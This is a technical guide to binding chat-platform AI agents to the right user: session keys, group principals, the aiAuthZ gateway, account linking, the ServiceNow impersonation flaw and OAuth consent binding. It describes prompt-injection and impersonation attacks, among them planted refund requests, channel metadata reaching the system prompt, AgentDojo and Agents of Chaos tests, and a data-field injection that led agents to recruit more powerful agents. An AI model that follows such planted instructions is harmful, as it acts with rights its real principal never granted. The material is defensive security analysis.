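For direct messages, the `dmScope` setting determines what goes into the key. OpenClaw's *Session Management*, in a February 2026 edition, gives the formats below. The peer ID identifies the sender, and the account ID identifies which of the operator's own accounts received the message. The last column shows how many sessions result when Alice writes from both Slack and WhatsApp and Bob writes from WhatsApp.

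| `dmScope` | Key format | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| `main` (default) | `agent:<agentId>:main` | 1 |
| `per-peer` | `agent:<agentId>:dm:<peerId>` | 3 |
| `per-channel-peer` | `agent:<agentId>:<channel>:dm:<peerId>` | 3 |
| `per-account-channel-peer` | `agent:<agentId>:<channel>:<accountId>:dm:<peerId>` | 3 |

Suppose that Alice's Slack ID is `U0207`, her WhatsApp number is +44 7700 900207 and Bob's is +44 7700 900311. Under `per-channel-peer`, an agent named `support` has these keys:

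- `agent:support:slack:dm:U0207`
- `agent:support:whatsapp:dm:+447700900207`
- `agent:support:whatsapp:dm:+447700900311`

Removing the channel, as `per-peer` does, still leaves three keys, because Slack and WhatsApp identify Alice differently. The count falls to two only if the operator links her accounts. If two services both identified people by phone number, `per-peer` would merge one person's sessions without any link. It could also merge the sessions of two strangers who had the same identifier on different services.

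The longest format, `per-account-channel-peer`, matters when the operator has several accounts on one channel. If the retailer had separate WhatsApp numbers for refunds and deliveries and Bob wrote to both, he would have two sessions under this format and one under `per-channel-peer`.

Copies of OpenClaw's documentation agree that `main` is the default but differ on other points. *Access control and allowlists* describes `per-peer` as one session across channels "of the same type", which does not fit a key that contains no channel. IT-Huset's *Session Management*, a third-party guide, uses `direct` in keys where the February edition uses `dm`. Anyone who writes rules that match the text of a key should therefore check the keys that their installed version produces.

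In Telegram forums, a group's key also includes the topic. The current edition of OpenClaw's *Session management* warns that Matrix room IDs and Signal group IDs are case-sensitive. A platform that converted them to lower case could therefore merge two conversations. Operators can send a group's messages to the main session while the agent's replies still go to the group. If the retailer did this, the agent would have Alice's private messages in its context when it answered the whole group.

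### What Bob could learn under the shared default

Under `main`, the model receives Alice's earlier messages when Bob writes. In an example from OpenClaw's documentation, Alice tells the agent about a medical appointment, and Bob then asks, "What were we talking about?" The model may answer from Alice's messages. At the retailer, Bob could learn which customers Alice had discussed, why she refunded them, and any address or order detail that `read_order` had returned for her. Bob would not need to deceive anyone and might see private details without asking for them.

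OpenClaw bases its tool policy on the current sender, so Bob would not gain the refund tool in this way. But a tool policy does not hide text already in the context. Anything Bob writes also remains there when Alice next asks for a refund, and by then the model can use the refund tool.

How far back Bob could reach into Alice's messages depends on the version. In an older copy of OpenClaw's *Session management* page, sessions reset daily at 4 a.m. by default. In the current edition, they don't reset automatically, and OpenClaw compacts a long conversation as it grows, so Alice's messages from last month might survive, at least in outline. Slack's Agent View and Assistant View are exceptions to the shared default, because each thread there gets its own session even under `main`. Alice's conversations in those views would stay separate, but her WhatsApp messages would still mix with Bob's.

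OpenClaw recommends `per-channel-peer` when several people can message an agent, and its security audit command suggests isolation when it detects multiple senders. Information can still pass between sessions that have separate transcripts. An optional setting, `rememberAcrossConversations`, meant only for personal or fully trusted agents, lets the agent retrieve material from its other private conversations. If the retailer turned it on, the agent could use Alice's messages to answer Bob, even though their sessions have separate keys. The agent's shared memory files can also carry information between sessions.

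Isolation also does not protect users who are hostile to one another. OpenClaw describes `dmScope` as a boundary for message context that does not protect the host machine, and recommends a separate Gateway for each group that does not trust the others. An agent's sessions are all in one database by default, so someone who got the agent to read files on the host might reach other people's transcripts, regardless of their session keys. The retailer's three tools do not include file access, and Alice and Bob work for the same business, so `per-channel-peer` is a reasonable choice for them. If customers could also message the agent, the retailer should run a separate Gateway for those customers.

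### Loading permissions before calling the model

An allowlist entry admits a sender but does not define that person's role. If Alice and Bob are both on the WhatsApp allowlist, the platform still has to match each account to the staff directory and load the tools for that person's job. If the directory has no match, the safest response is to open the session with no tools or refuse the message.

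Suppose Bob changes his WhatsApp profile name to "Alice" and writes, "It's Alice, please refund order 1043." The signature is valid because WhatsApp did deliver the message. The sender ID is Bob's phone number, which is on the allowlist and maps to Bob's session. The directory lists that number under a contractor, so the platform loads `read_order` and `send_message`. The model receives the message only after these tools are loaded, and even if it treats the message as Alice's, it has no refund tool to call.

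This defence depends on the directory being up to date. If the retailer gave Alice's old work phone to Bob and did not update the entry, every step would succeed and Bob would receive Alice's role. WhatsApp numbers can pass from one person to another, so the retailer may need to record an expiry date for an ID even if it is permanent enough for a chat service.

### Permission to trigger the agent and text from other people

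Before it calls the model, the platform also decides which surrounding text to include. OpenClaw controls this with `contextVisibility`, a setting separate from permission to trigger the agent. It has three values:

- `all`, the default, keeps this text as received.
- `allowlist` keeps only text from senders that the active allowlist admits.
- `allowlist_quote` does the same but also keeps one explicitly quoted reply.

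Suppose Bob cannot trigger the agent in the support team's Slack room, but he writes in a thread there that order 1043 needs a refund. Alice then asks the agent in that thread to deal with the customer's complaint. Under `all`, the model receives Bob's message in a session where it can issue refunds. Under `allowlist`, OpenClaw removes the message. Under `allowlist_quote`, OpenClaw keeps it if Alice quotes it. This exception makes sense because she has chosen to show the message to the agent, but quoting it does not mean she approves of it.

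OpenClaw classes reports that such text is visible as suggestions for hardening, not as security bypasses, unless they show that someone has crossed a trust boundary. This is defensible because an agent often needs to read what other people wrote to answer a question about it. Even so, the retailer should restrict context in any room where the agent can issue refunds, and still check the order number when the model proposes a call.

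Filtering by sender also misses text that has no obvious sender. Suwansathit and colleagues describe an advisory about OpenClaw adding a Slack channel's metadata to the system prompt. A channel's name or description could then reach the model at the top of the instruction hierarchy, even if the person who wrote it could not trigger the agent.

### Sessions that start from a schedule or a webhook

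Some sessions begin without a message from a person. Alice might schedule a report of unresolved refunds for six every morning, or a payment company might send a webhook when a customer disputes a charge. By default, OpenClaw gives each run of a scheduled job a fresh session and isolates webhook sessions by hook. The February edition gives their keys as `cron:<job.id>` and `hook:<uuid>`. Neither key identifies a person, so the platform must determine the principal from something other than the sender of a current message.

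For new automations, OpenClaw records the verified human who initiated the work as the creator. The creator has some rights to manage and share the resulting session, but this record does not change which tools the agent may use. OpenClaw records the creator separately from the user whose authority a tool runs under, because using someone's authority does not show that they asked for the task. The retailer needs to record both. For the morning report, the creator is Alice, and the authority could come from a service account that can read orders but not refund them.

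The platform also has to decide whether to use the permissions Alice had when she created the job or the ones she has now. When OpenClaw resumes interrupted work after a restart, it uses the current authority of the session's recorded owner, or of its creator if it has no owner, and applies the session's current tool policy. It skips the session if that person has lost access, and saved copies of old permissions do not grant any access. The retailer could apply this rule to every scheduled run, so that Alice's jobs would stop when she left the company.

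A webhook from the payment company needs its own signature check. A valid signature shows that the company sent the event, which may be enough authority to report a dispute but not to order a refund. The event might also include a comment from the customer, which is untrusted text even though the request is signed. When the retailer registers the webhook, it could limit the session's permissions to `read_order` and posting in one room.

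The system should fix the session key at the same time as the sender and channel. OpenClaw's February edition lets a hook replace the random key with its own. If the outside service could choose that key, it could choose which conversation received the customer's comment, including one where Alice can issue refunds.

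## How long a binding lasts when speakers change

In a direct chat, every message comes from the same account, so the platform can fix the principal once and keep it until the session ends. A group has several senders. Suppose the retailer runs a WhatsApp group for support staff in which Alice and Bob may both trigger the agent. OpenClaw gives the whole group one session, so the model receives Alice's and Bob's messages in the same context.

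At 14:00, Alice asks the agent to refund order 1042 once the warehouse confirms the kettle has come back. At 14:03, Bob replies that order 1043 has the same fault and asks for a refund too. The warehouse's confirmation arrives at 14:06, and the model proposes both refunds. The platform has to decide whose authority applies to each call.

### Choosing a principal in a group thread

The table compares four rules the platform could follow, taking only each person's role into account.

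| Whose authority applies | Principal at 14:06 | Order 1042, Alice's request | Order 1043, Bob's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first speaker's | Alice | Allowed | Allowed |
| The latest speaker's | Bob | Refused | Refused |
| The sender's, for each request | Alice for 1042, Bob for 1043 | Allowed | Refused |
| Only what every speaker may do | Alice and Bob together | Refused | Refused |

The simplest rule is to keep the session bound to its first speaker, because the platform then binds only once per session. In this example, the rule lets Bob's refund through on Alice's authority. The task field in the binding record could still block the refund, because Alice named only order 1042, but it would help little if she had asked the agent to deal with the morning's complaints. If Bob had opened the session, Alice could not issue a refund in the group until the session ended.

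Rebinding to the latest speaker at each message is only inconvenient in this example, because Bob's reply blocks Alice's refund. It becomes dangerous if the order is reversed, so that Bob asks for a refund on order 1043, Alice writes "Thanks, back in ten minutes", and the agent then carries out Bob's request with Alice's rights.

OpenClaw's collect mode queues incoming messages and passes them on as one batch. According to OSV's *GHSA-jwrq-8g5x-5fhm* (2026), versions before 2026.4.14 could run a batch from several people with the last sender's authorisation, so an earlier message could run with rights its sender lacked. The fix splits each batch by the senders' authorisation before processing it.

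Checking permissions against the sender of each request gives the right result no matter who writes first. But the platform has to know which request a tool call belongs to, and it cannot rely on the model for this. It can instead load the sender's tools for each message and finish that turn before starting the next. Any call the model proposes during Bob's turn then runs under Bob's permissions.

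OpenClaw's `toolsBySender` setting overrides a group's tool policy for particular senders. The retailer could deny `issue_refund` to the group and allow it for Alice's phone number. The setting also accepts display names, which the retailer should avoid here as on an allowlist. Bob's message stays in the context during Alice's next turn, so the platform still has to check the order number.

Alice's refund also involves a wait, because her turn ends without it and a warehouse event restarts the work six minutes later. The platform therefore needs to store her identity, the order number and her message's identifier with the pending job. Software can lose such details when it restarts. OSV's *CVE-2026-43583* (2026) describes an OpenClaw flaw in which queued outgoing media could bypass the group's tool policy after the service restarted and recovered its queue.

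People in a group may also disagree. Yang and colleagues set two fixed constraints on an agent with several users. The agent may not satisfy a request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone with more authority, and it may reveal a person's information only to people whom the policy authorises. If Bob told the agent not to refund order 1042, the first constraint would stop it from putting his request ahead of Alice's. The retailer might still let Bob pause the refund, since a late payment is easier to correct than a mistaken one. The second constraint matters because the whole group can read the agent's reply, and Alice may be entitled to see a customer's payment history when others in the group are not.

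### Giving the room its own permissions

The platform can also give the conversation its own permissions instead of choosing between the speakers. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for shared Slack rooms, works this way. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) concludes that when several people steer one agent, no single choice of whose permissions to apply would always be right. The agent therefore has its own accounts in the systems it uses, and an administrator decides what it may access from each room.

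According to Anthropic's glossary, the earlier Claude app for Slack opened a session for each request and had each user link their own account, while Claude Tag keeps one shared session per thread. Everyone in a room now gets the same capabilities. This arrangement suits work that continues after the requester has logged off, and it keeps personal credentials out of shared rooms.

Bob could issue refunds in any room with `issue_refund`, which is a drawback for the retailer. This meets Siu and colleagues' formal condition for a confused deputy, although an administrator has accepted the result in advance. Anthropic describes a similar case, in which someone without direct access to a code repository can ask the agent to read it.

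Anthropic suggests administrators can set a room's permissions to suit its least-privileged member. The retailer would then not allow refunds in any room that includes Bob. Alice could issue them from a room for support leads, or from a direct message, where Claude Tag runs on the user's own account.

Administrators on the Enterprise plan can also restrict the agent to people with certain roles, though this restriction is off by default. If someone without such a role replies in a thread, the agent receives notice of the message but not its text, according to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*. By default, the agent is also kept out of any room that includes a Slack guest, and a contractor such as Bob might be one.

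Anthropic plans to add a check on the requester, so that the agent acts only when both the room's permissions and that person's own permissions allow it. Bob would then be unable to issue a refund from any room. However, in a thread with several speakers, the platform would again have to identify the requester.

### Expiry and revocation during a task

Suppose the binding record for Alice's request expires at 14:30. If the warehouse does not confirm the return until 14:40, the platform refuses the refund and asks Alice to repeat her request. A short expiry limits how long anyone can misuse a session, but it interrupts slow tasks. The platform should check the expiry time immediately before each call, because a record that was valid when the model started work may have expired since.

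Expiry at 14:30 does not help if Alice's rights change before then. Suppose the retailer removes her refund rights at 14:05 and the agent attempts a refund at 14:06. If the platform copied her permissions when the session opened, the refund goes through because the copy remains valid until 14:30. If the platform reloads them with each message, the refund still goes through because her last message came at 14:00. The platform would stop the refund if it looked up her permissions at the time of the call.

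The platform should take the requester's identity from the message and look up that person's current rights at every call. If Alice had asked for forty refunds and lost her rights after fifteen, the platform would refuse the sixteenth. It could not recall the first fifteen payments, so it would need to report its progress and let another support lead decide about the remaining twenty-five.

Revocation also has to apply to connections that are already open. OSV's *CVE-2026-34503* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.28, which did not close live connections when an operator removed a device or revoked its token. Someone with revoked credentials could keep using the agent until they had to reconnect. Corgea's *OpenClaw* advisory describes a related fault, fixed in version 2026.4.15. The Gateway read its access tokens at startup, so until the next restart it could keep accepting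 a token that an operator had replaced.

Binding permissions to a room makes some revocations easier. An administrator can delete a set of Claude Tag credentials from every room that used them, although running sessions may keep a credential for a short time. Removing one person's rights is less effective because scheduled jobs run with the room's credentials. A job that Alice created could still reach the same systems after she lost her own access to them. Claude Tag also does not enforce an organisation's Slack policy on session length.

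### How aiAuthZ binds each message

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a preprint dated 8 July, describes a gateway that verifies the user's identity on every message and checks permissions on every tool call. The gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for. Each user has a secret key and one of four roles: owner, member, guest or system. The agent's runtime has its own token, which never represents a user.

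The design uses an HMAC, the same kind of keyed hash that chat services use to sign webhooks, but here each key belongs to one person. For a message m, the signature is

σ = HMAC-SHA256(k_u, J(u, s, SHA-256(m), n, t))

Here k_u is the user's key, and J converts the five fields to a standard form of JSON so that both sides process identical bytes. The fields have these purposes.

| Field | What it prevents |
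|---|---|
| User identifier, u | Bob presenting a message signed with his key as Alice's |
| Session identifier, s | Someone moving a genuine message into another session |
| Hash of the content, SHA-256(m) | Someone changing the order number after Alice has signed |
| Nonce, n, a random value for one use | Someone sending the same signed message twice |
| Timestamp, t | Someone saving a message and sending it much later |

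Alice's request for a refund on order 1042 would pass through the gateway as follows.

1. Software holding Alice's key signs the message and sends it to the gateway.
2. The gateway checks that the timestamp falls within the permitted window, 300 seconds by default.
3. It computes the HMAC with its own copy of Alice's key and compares the result with the signature.
4. It checks that nobody has used the nonce before, and stores it in the same operation so that two simultaneous copies cannot both pass.
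5. If this is the first verified message in the session, the gateway binds the session to Alice. Otherwise, it checks that the session already belongs to her.
6. It makes this the session's active message, with an identifier and a limited lifetime.
7. When the model proposes a refund, the runtime sends the gateway the call, the session identifier and the active message's identifier.
8. The gateway finds the user behind that message, checks the user's role, the argument values and the rate limits, and allows or denies the call before anything runs.

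The timestamp and the nonce together prevent replays. If an attacker copied Alice's signed request and sent it again two minutes later, the timestamp and signature would pass, but the gateway would reject the repeated nonce. After ten minutes, the timestamp would fail. The time limit also lets the gateway delete a nonce once its message is too old to pass.

This protection depends on where the gateway keeps the nonces. If the retailer ran two copies of the gateway with separate stores, an attacker could take a message that one copy had accepted and replay it to the other. Kodathala therefore requires all copies to share a store. An attacker could also replay a message after a restart if the nonces were kept only in memory. The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which checks signed tool requests from coding agents, prevents this by writing each nonce to disk before it accepts a request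 and refusing requests signed before it started. Its default window is 30 seconds, which gives an attacker less time but also leaves less room for slow delivery or inaccurate clocks.

In aiAuthZ, the nonce applies to the user's message, and the model can propose several calls under one message, so the payment system must still refuse a second refund for the same order.

### The first-user rule and the latest sender

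Kodathala describes a session's user in two ways that seem to conflict. In one, the active user is whoever sent the latest verified message. In the other, the first verified message binds the session to its sender, and the gateway rejects anyone else who writes into that session.

The two descriptions agree if "the latest verified message" means the latest one that the gateway accepted. On this reading, aiAuthZ keeps the same user for the whole session, because the gateway accepts later messages only from the sender of the first. Each newly accepted message replaces the active identifier and starts a new lifetime, so that user must write again to renew the authority.

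In the WhatsApp group, Alice's message at 14:00 would bind the session to her. The gateway would reject Bob's message at 14:03 even with a valid signature from his own key. To serve both, the platform would need a separate gateway session for each person in the group. Bob's session would have his role, and the gateway would deny him refunds under that role. The runtime could still copy his words into Alice's context as group history, because the gateway does not inspect what the model reads.

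If Alice wrote "The customer is waiting" at 14:04, that would become the active message. A refund call with the identifier of her 14:00 request would then fail, but the same call with the newer identifier could succeed. The identifier therefore shows that Alice wrote recently, but not that she requested this refund in that message. If the model followed a planted instruction during her session, it would also act under her authority, limited only by the rules for her role.

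The 300-second window governs how late a message may arrive, and a separate limit governs how long it stays active afterwards. If the retailer set that limit to five minutes, a refund at 14:06 would fail unless Alice had written again since 14:00. A longer limit would suit slow tasks but leave more time for the agent to act on authority she no longer meant to give.

### Who holds the signing key

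Kodathala assumes that each user receives a key through a separate secure route and keeps it secret. The project includes a small Python library that signs messages with an HMAC on the user's side. Someone writing from the ordinary WhatsApp or Slack app cannot run that library, and the app will not compute the HMAC itself.

The software that connects the chat service to the gateway would therefore have to sign for them. This connector would verify the webhook, read the sender's permanent identifier, find the matching person and sign with that person's key. The signature would prove that the connector attributed the message to Alice, and the gateway would have to trust that attribution. If the connector matched people by display name, Bob could call himself "Alice" and the connector would sign his message with her key, so it would pass every later check.

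The connector would also hold the keys of everyone who uses the agent. If the retailer kept them in OpenClaw's adapters, they would be on the agent's machine, which Kodathala treats as untrusted. A manipulated agent that could read files there might find Alice's key and sign messages as her. The retailer should run the connector on a separate machine that the agent cannot access. Giving each person a separate key adds little security when a single program holds all the keys. The signature still protects messages between the connector and the gateway against changes and replays.

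A company could avoid this by giving staff its own app, with a key on each person's device. Even then, the gateway needs a copy of every key to check an HMAC, so it could produce a valid signature itself. Kodathala acknowledges that the records would not convince an outsider who distrusted the operator. With public-key signatures, the user would hold a private key and the gateway only a public one, but this would require more key management and make checks slower.

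### Tests of the gateway

Kodathala's largest test covered 15 models and eight attack scenarios adapted from Agents of Chaos, each with dangerous tools available. Each model faced each scenario five times at different settings of temperature, which controls how much its output varies. A single dangerous call in the five runs counted as a failure to refuse. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three each. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model per case, refused four. Qwen3 Max refused one of the four scenarios it completed before its provider limited access.

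With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool, so residual attack success was 0% for every model. Kodathala had fixed the caller as a non-owner, so the test did not check whether the gateway would identify the caller correctly. Kodathala had also written a policy that denied non-owners the tools each attack needed, so the denials were certain as long as the code worked. The test does show how much refusals vary between models, and that this variation need not affect which calls reach the tools.

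The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide, while a model call took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds. The gateway's time excludes the network trip to a separate machine, so the retailer should allow extra time for that.

A second test used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent reads. Kodathala ran 20 pairings of a user task with an attack under each condition, using Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Neither model completed an attack without a defence. With spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text for the model, two of the 20 attacks on Gemini succeeded. The gateway blocked all seven calls that the models made in pursuit of the attacker's goals, including payments and two password changes.

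The gateway also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80% for both models. Kodathala attributes the blocking to a list of approved payees rather than identity checks, because the planted instructions ran under the same user's authority as the real task. Any system with the same list would have blocked the same calls. The seven blocked calls are therefore evidence for checking argument values, but not evidence for or against rebinding at each message.

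The comparison most relevant to identity used the nine Agents of Chaos cases that Kodathala considered within the gateway's scope. Seven were authorisation failures, and two involved excessive resource use. The full aiAuthZ policy blocked all nine. A version that checked only tools and arguments, modelled on the Open Agent Passport, blocked four. A version with delegation tokens but no argument rules, modelled on the Agent Identity Protocol, blocked none. Kodathala notes that the protocol's designers meant it to work alongside a separate policy engine.

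In the five cases that the argument-only version missed, an attacker used a tool that the owner also needed, with ordinary argument values. The retailer would have the same problem if Alice and Bob each requested a £30 refund on order 1042. The two calls would be identical, so a rule based only on the tool and its arguments would have to allow both or refuse both. A policy that also checks who the caller is can allow Alice's call and refuse Bob's.

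The difference between nine and four therefore isolates the value of knowing who the caller is, but not the value of rechecking identity at each message. A platform that bound each session once to the correct person could make the same decisions, provided nobody else wrote in that session. A test of what rechecking adds would need to include changing speakers, expired messages and stolen sessions. The project's 58 software tests cover signatures, nonces and session binding, and all pass, but they check that the code behaves as expected, not how well it performs in a busy group.

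Kodathala's other tests were smaller:

- Across reconstructions of the seven authorisation cases, six models made six dangerous calls in total, and the gateway blocked them all.
- Five models received a harmful instruction inside logs of four lengths, from about 500 to 48,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). They attempted the harmful call in 12 of the 20 combinations, and the gateway blocked all 12.
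- In a live trial over the Model Context Protocol, a standard connection between agents and tools, the gateway blocked all four dangerous calls. In another trial with a real OpenClaw installation, it verified a non-owner's signed message and then denied a shell command.
- The gateway issues a signed QR code as a receipt for each accepted message. On average, 94% of receipts remained verifiable across eight kinds of handling, such as compression and screenshots, and the checker accepted none of 25 forgeries made with the wrong key.

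The gateway can control only the calls that reach it. When Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools enabled in two agent runtimes, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. The project includes a program that detects built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's, and a network configuration that lets the agent connect to the outside only through the gateway. The gateway can also hold the passwords for outside services and use them only after it has approved a call. If the retailer moved its payment credentials from the agent's machine to the gateway, the agent could issue refunds only through the gateway.

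Kodathala, the preprint's only author, also wrote the policies, adapted the attacks and reimplemented the two rival designs. The comparison therefore does not measure how the original systems would perform. Kodathala did not compare aiAuthZ with defences that work inside the agent, such as CaMeL and Progent, so the results do not show how much security comes from moving the decision to another machine. Other researchers can use the publicly released code, policies and records of the model runs to check the decisions and try stricter tests.

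## Accounts, tasks and approvals that span two channels

Slack identifies Alice as `U0207`, and WhatsApp identifies her by her phone number. The retailer can't learn from either service that both accounts belong to her. The platform needs to store account links, which connect each chat account to a person in the staff directory. With both accounts linked to staff number 207, Alice can ask for a refund on Slack and deal with it later on WhatsApp. A wrong link would give someone else her role, just as an out-of-date directory entry would.

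Linking accounts can also merge their conversations. In OpenClaw, an operator can list one person's accounts under a single name in the `identityLinks` setting. That name replaces the sender's identifier in the session key, so Alice's direct messages from both channels go into one session. The retailer could instead give her two accounts the same role but keep their sessions separate. Alice would have to repeat some details when she switched channels, but a mistaken link would not add her Slack messages to a stranger's session.

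### Three ways to link an account

An administrator can enter the links by hand, as in OpenClaw. A link entered this way shows only that the administrator believed the number was Alice's, so its reliability depends on how they checked. Taking the number from a phone the retailer issued to her is a good check, unlike copying it from an unexpected email. Manual entry suits a small team, but someone has to remove the link when a number passes to someone else.

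Alternatively, Alice can sign in to her staff account from each chat account. ServiceNow, whose software large organisations use for internal requests, offers this for its chatbot. When someone opens a conversation with the bot in Microsoft Teams, they can link their account or continue as a guest. The link leads to a sign-in page, and the person then confirms the connection. ServiceNow's *Redirect user authentication to a Service Portal* (2026) describes a similar step for other services, including Slack and WhatsApp. If Alice did this once from each service, both sign-ins would lead to staff number 207, and the platform would not need to compare the two chat accounts directly.

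A completed sign-in shows that someone who could sign in as Alice agreed to link the accounts. Because people can forward sign-in links, someone else might have controlled the chat account.

ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* (2024) also describes an optional feature that links accounts automatically when a chat user's email address matches one in ServiceNow's user table. The sample script takes the chat user's address from a Microsoft account field, so the user can't simply type someone else's. However, if two ServiceNow users had the same address, the script would use the last one it found. A safer script would link accounts only if exactly one user matched.

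Email matching doesn't suit Alice's phone, because WhatsApp identifies her by number. The platform would have to ask for her email address, which Bob also knows. *Elicitation* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol standard on requesting information from users, gives trusting a typed email address as an example of how not to identify someone.

| Method | What it proves | How it can fail |
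|---|---|---|
| Administrator mapping | An administrator accepted that the account was Alice's | The number is wrong or has a new owner |
| Sign-in from each account | Someone able to sign in as Alice agreed to the link | Alice signs in through a link that Bob forwarded |
| Matching email addresses | The chat account and the directory have the same address | The requester chose the address, or nobody verified it |

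The retailer has few support leads, so it could map their accounts by hand and have each lead confirm the link by signing in. Matching accounts by email address might be enough to let staff ask general questions from a Slack workspace where the retailer controls the addresses, but it would be a poor basis for letting them issue refunds.

### The ServiceNow flaw, CVE-2025-12420

A flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform shows the risk of relying on email matching to grant access to powerful tools. Employees can message its chatbot, Virtual Agent, from services such as Slack to reset passwords or order equipment. Each outside service has an integration, which can authenticate to Virtual Agent with a fixed secret. The secret identifies the integration but not the employee, so account linking determines which ServiceNow user is writing. Virtual Agent then carries out the rest of the conversation as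 that user.

ServiceNow reused this arrangement when it opened Virtual Agent to AI agents. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that the new integrations had the same secret on every customer's system. Anyone who learned it could contact any customer that had the integrations active. The secret alone gave little access, because Virtual Agent still treated its holder as an outsider. But the integrations also linked the holder to a ServiceNow user based only on an email address. An attacker who knew an administrator's address could act as that administrator in the conversation. Multi-factor authentication and single sign-on did not prevent this, because the attacker never had to sign in.

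AppOmni judged the impersonation fairly limited on its own. An attacker could message support staff in an administrator's name, but the replies went to an address the attacker did not control. The AI agents made it far more serious. An internal workflow could run any active agent the linked user had permission to use, even one that nobody had deployed to a chat channel. ServiceNow supplied customers with an example agent that could create records in any table. In Costello's demonstration, this agent ran with an administrator's rights, created a new account and made it an administrator.

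AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed most of its hosted systems on 30 October and supplied updates to customers who run their own. It disclosed the flaw publicly on 12 January 2026. According to GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), ServiceNow rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 9.8 under an older version of the scoring system. The fixed versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API.

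ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because actions taken through a false link would probably be logged under the impersonated user's name.

ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the powerful example agent. AppOmni considers this enough to stop the demonstrated attack, but warns that customers may have made the same choices in their own integrations. It recommends requiring multi-factor authentication whenever someone links an account, which would have stopped the impersonation. This requires both changing the setting in ServiceNow and having the linking script carry out the challenge and check the result. AppOmni also advises reviewing new agents before release and disabling unused ones,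 since an agent could be open to misuse just because it was active.

AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. That ranking deserves some caution because AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow agents, but ServiceNow's own advisory confirms that an unauthenticated person could impersonate a user and do whatever that user could do. Willing (2026) observes in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* that the attack did not require clever prompt injection. A model that resisted every planted instruction could still have obeyed the attacker, because the platform had already identified the attacker as an administrator.

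Least privilege would have reduced the damage. An outsider whom the retailer's platform mistook for Alice could still have read orders, issued refunds and sent messages, but could not have created staff accounts, even if Alice had the right to do so elsewhere.

Linking accounts correctly does not protect an agent from malicious instructions in the data it reads. CyberScoop also describes AppOmni's tests of a separate attack on ServiceNow agents, in which a user with few rights put instructions in a data field. An agent working for a user with more rights later read them and recruited more powerful agents to act on them. The attack worked even though the platform had correctly identified the user with more rights.

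### Consent that starts in chat and ends in a browser

An agent may need access to a person's account with another company. For example, if Alice asks whether the kettle is on its way back, the agent might need to see her courier account. The platform sends her a link, she signs in on the courier's website and approves the access, and the platform receives an OAuth token, which it stores under her name.

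The request came through a chat account and the approval through a browser, so the platform has to check that both came from the same person. Otherwise, Bob could start the request and send the approval link to Alice with a plausible explanation. She would sign in to her own courier account and approve, thinking she was connecting it for herself. The platform would then store her token under Bob's name, and his sessions could use her account. *Elicitation* describes this attack and requires the server, the program that provides the tools, to check that the person who approves the request is the one who started it.

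Amazon documents such a check for AgentCore Identity, its service for managing agents' credentials. AWS's *OAuth 2.0 authorization URL session binding* describes the problem as a user sending the link to someone else by mistake. For Alice's request, the check would work as follows.

1. The agent asks AgentCore Identity for access to the courier on Alice's behalf. AgentCore Identity creates a consent link and a session identifier, both valid for ten minutes.
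2. Alice opens the link and approves the access on the courier's website.
3. AgentCore Identity redirects her browser to a page that the retailer has registered in advance.
4. The retailer's application reads who is signed in from the browser's current session and compares that person with the one who made the request.
5. If they match, the application sends AgentCore Identity the user's identity and the session identifier. Only then does AgentCore Identity fetch the token and store it.

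If Bob had started the request and Alice had opened the link, the names in step 4 would differ. The application would do nothing further, or log the attempt, and AgentCore Identity would not fetch the token.

AWS tells developers to take the identity in step 4 from the browser, not from a remote session cache. A cache might return the identity of the person who started the request, and the application would then compare that identity with itself. Developers can also overlook this step because Amazon's starter toolkit handles it during local testing. Once they deploy the agent, they have to provide the page and the comparison themselves.

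In the Model Context Protocol's example, the server makes the comparison earlier. The link opens a page on the server's own site, which checks the browser's session before sending the user to the other company. Either order prevents the platform from storing Alice's token under Bob's name, but checking first also means Alice never sees the courier's consent page for a request she didn't make.

In this part of the protocol, a response of "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the link. Alice might close the page without signing in. The server therefore has to check its own records before it treats the account as connected, and the agent should not tell her it is connected until the server has confirmed it. The protocol prohibits clients from fetching the link in advance, but some chat apps fetch links to create previews, so the retailer should make sure that opening a link never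 counts as consent.

The comparison in step 4 works only if the platform has already linked the chat account to a staff member. When Alice first connects her phone, the platform has no such record to check, so Bob could start the process from his own WhatsApp account and forward the sign-in URL to her. If she were already signed in, she might only have to press "Confirm" to give his number her role.

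The retailer could prevent this by starting the linking process on the staff website. Alice would sign in, enter her phone number, receive a code on WhatsApp and type it into the same web page. This would show that the person signed in as Alice could read messages sent to that number. Bob could not add his phone to her record this way without signing in as her. The message with the code should name the staff account requesting the link, because Bob could still enter Alice's number on his own page and ask her for the code.

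Some software can't show a consent page or complete the check afterwards. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now offers a managed consent portal* (2026) describes a web page where users of agents in coding tools can connect their accounts before a session begins. The retailer could give its staff a similar page, so they would see their connections in one place and be less likely to trust an unexpected consent link in a chat.

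### Moving a live task to another channel

At 14:00, Alice asks on Slack for a refund on order 1042 once the warehouse has the kettle, and the platform numbers the task 8841. At 14:04, she writes from WhatsApp, "I'm leaving my desk, carry on with 8841 here." The number identifies the task but doesn't prove that the sender owns it, because Bob could have seen it in a screenshot or in the team's Slack room and sent the same message.

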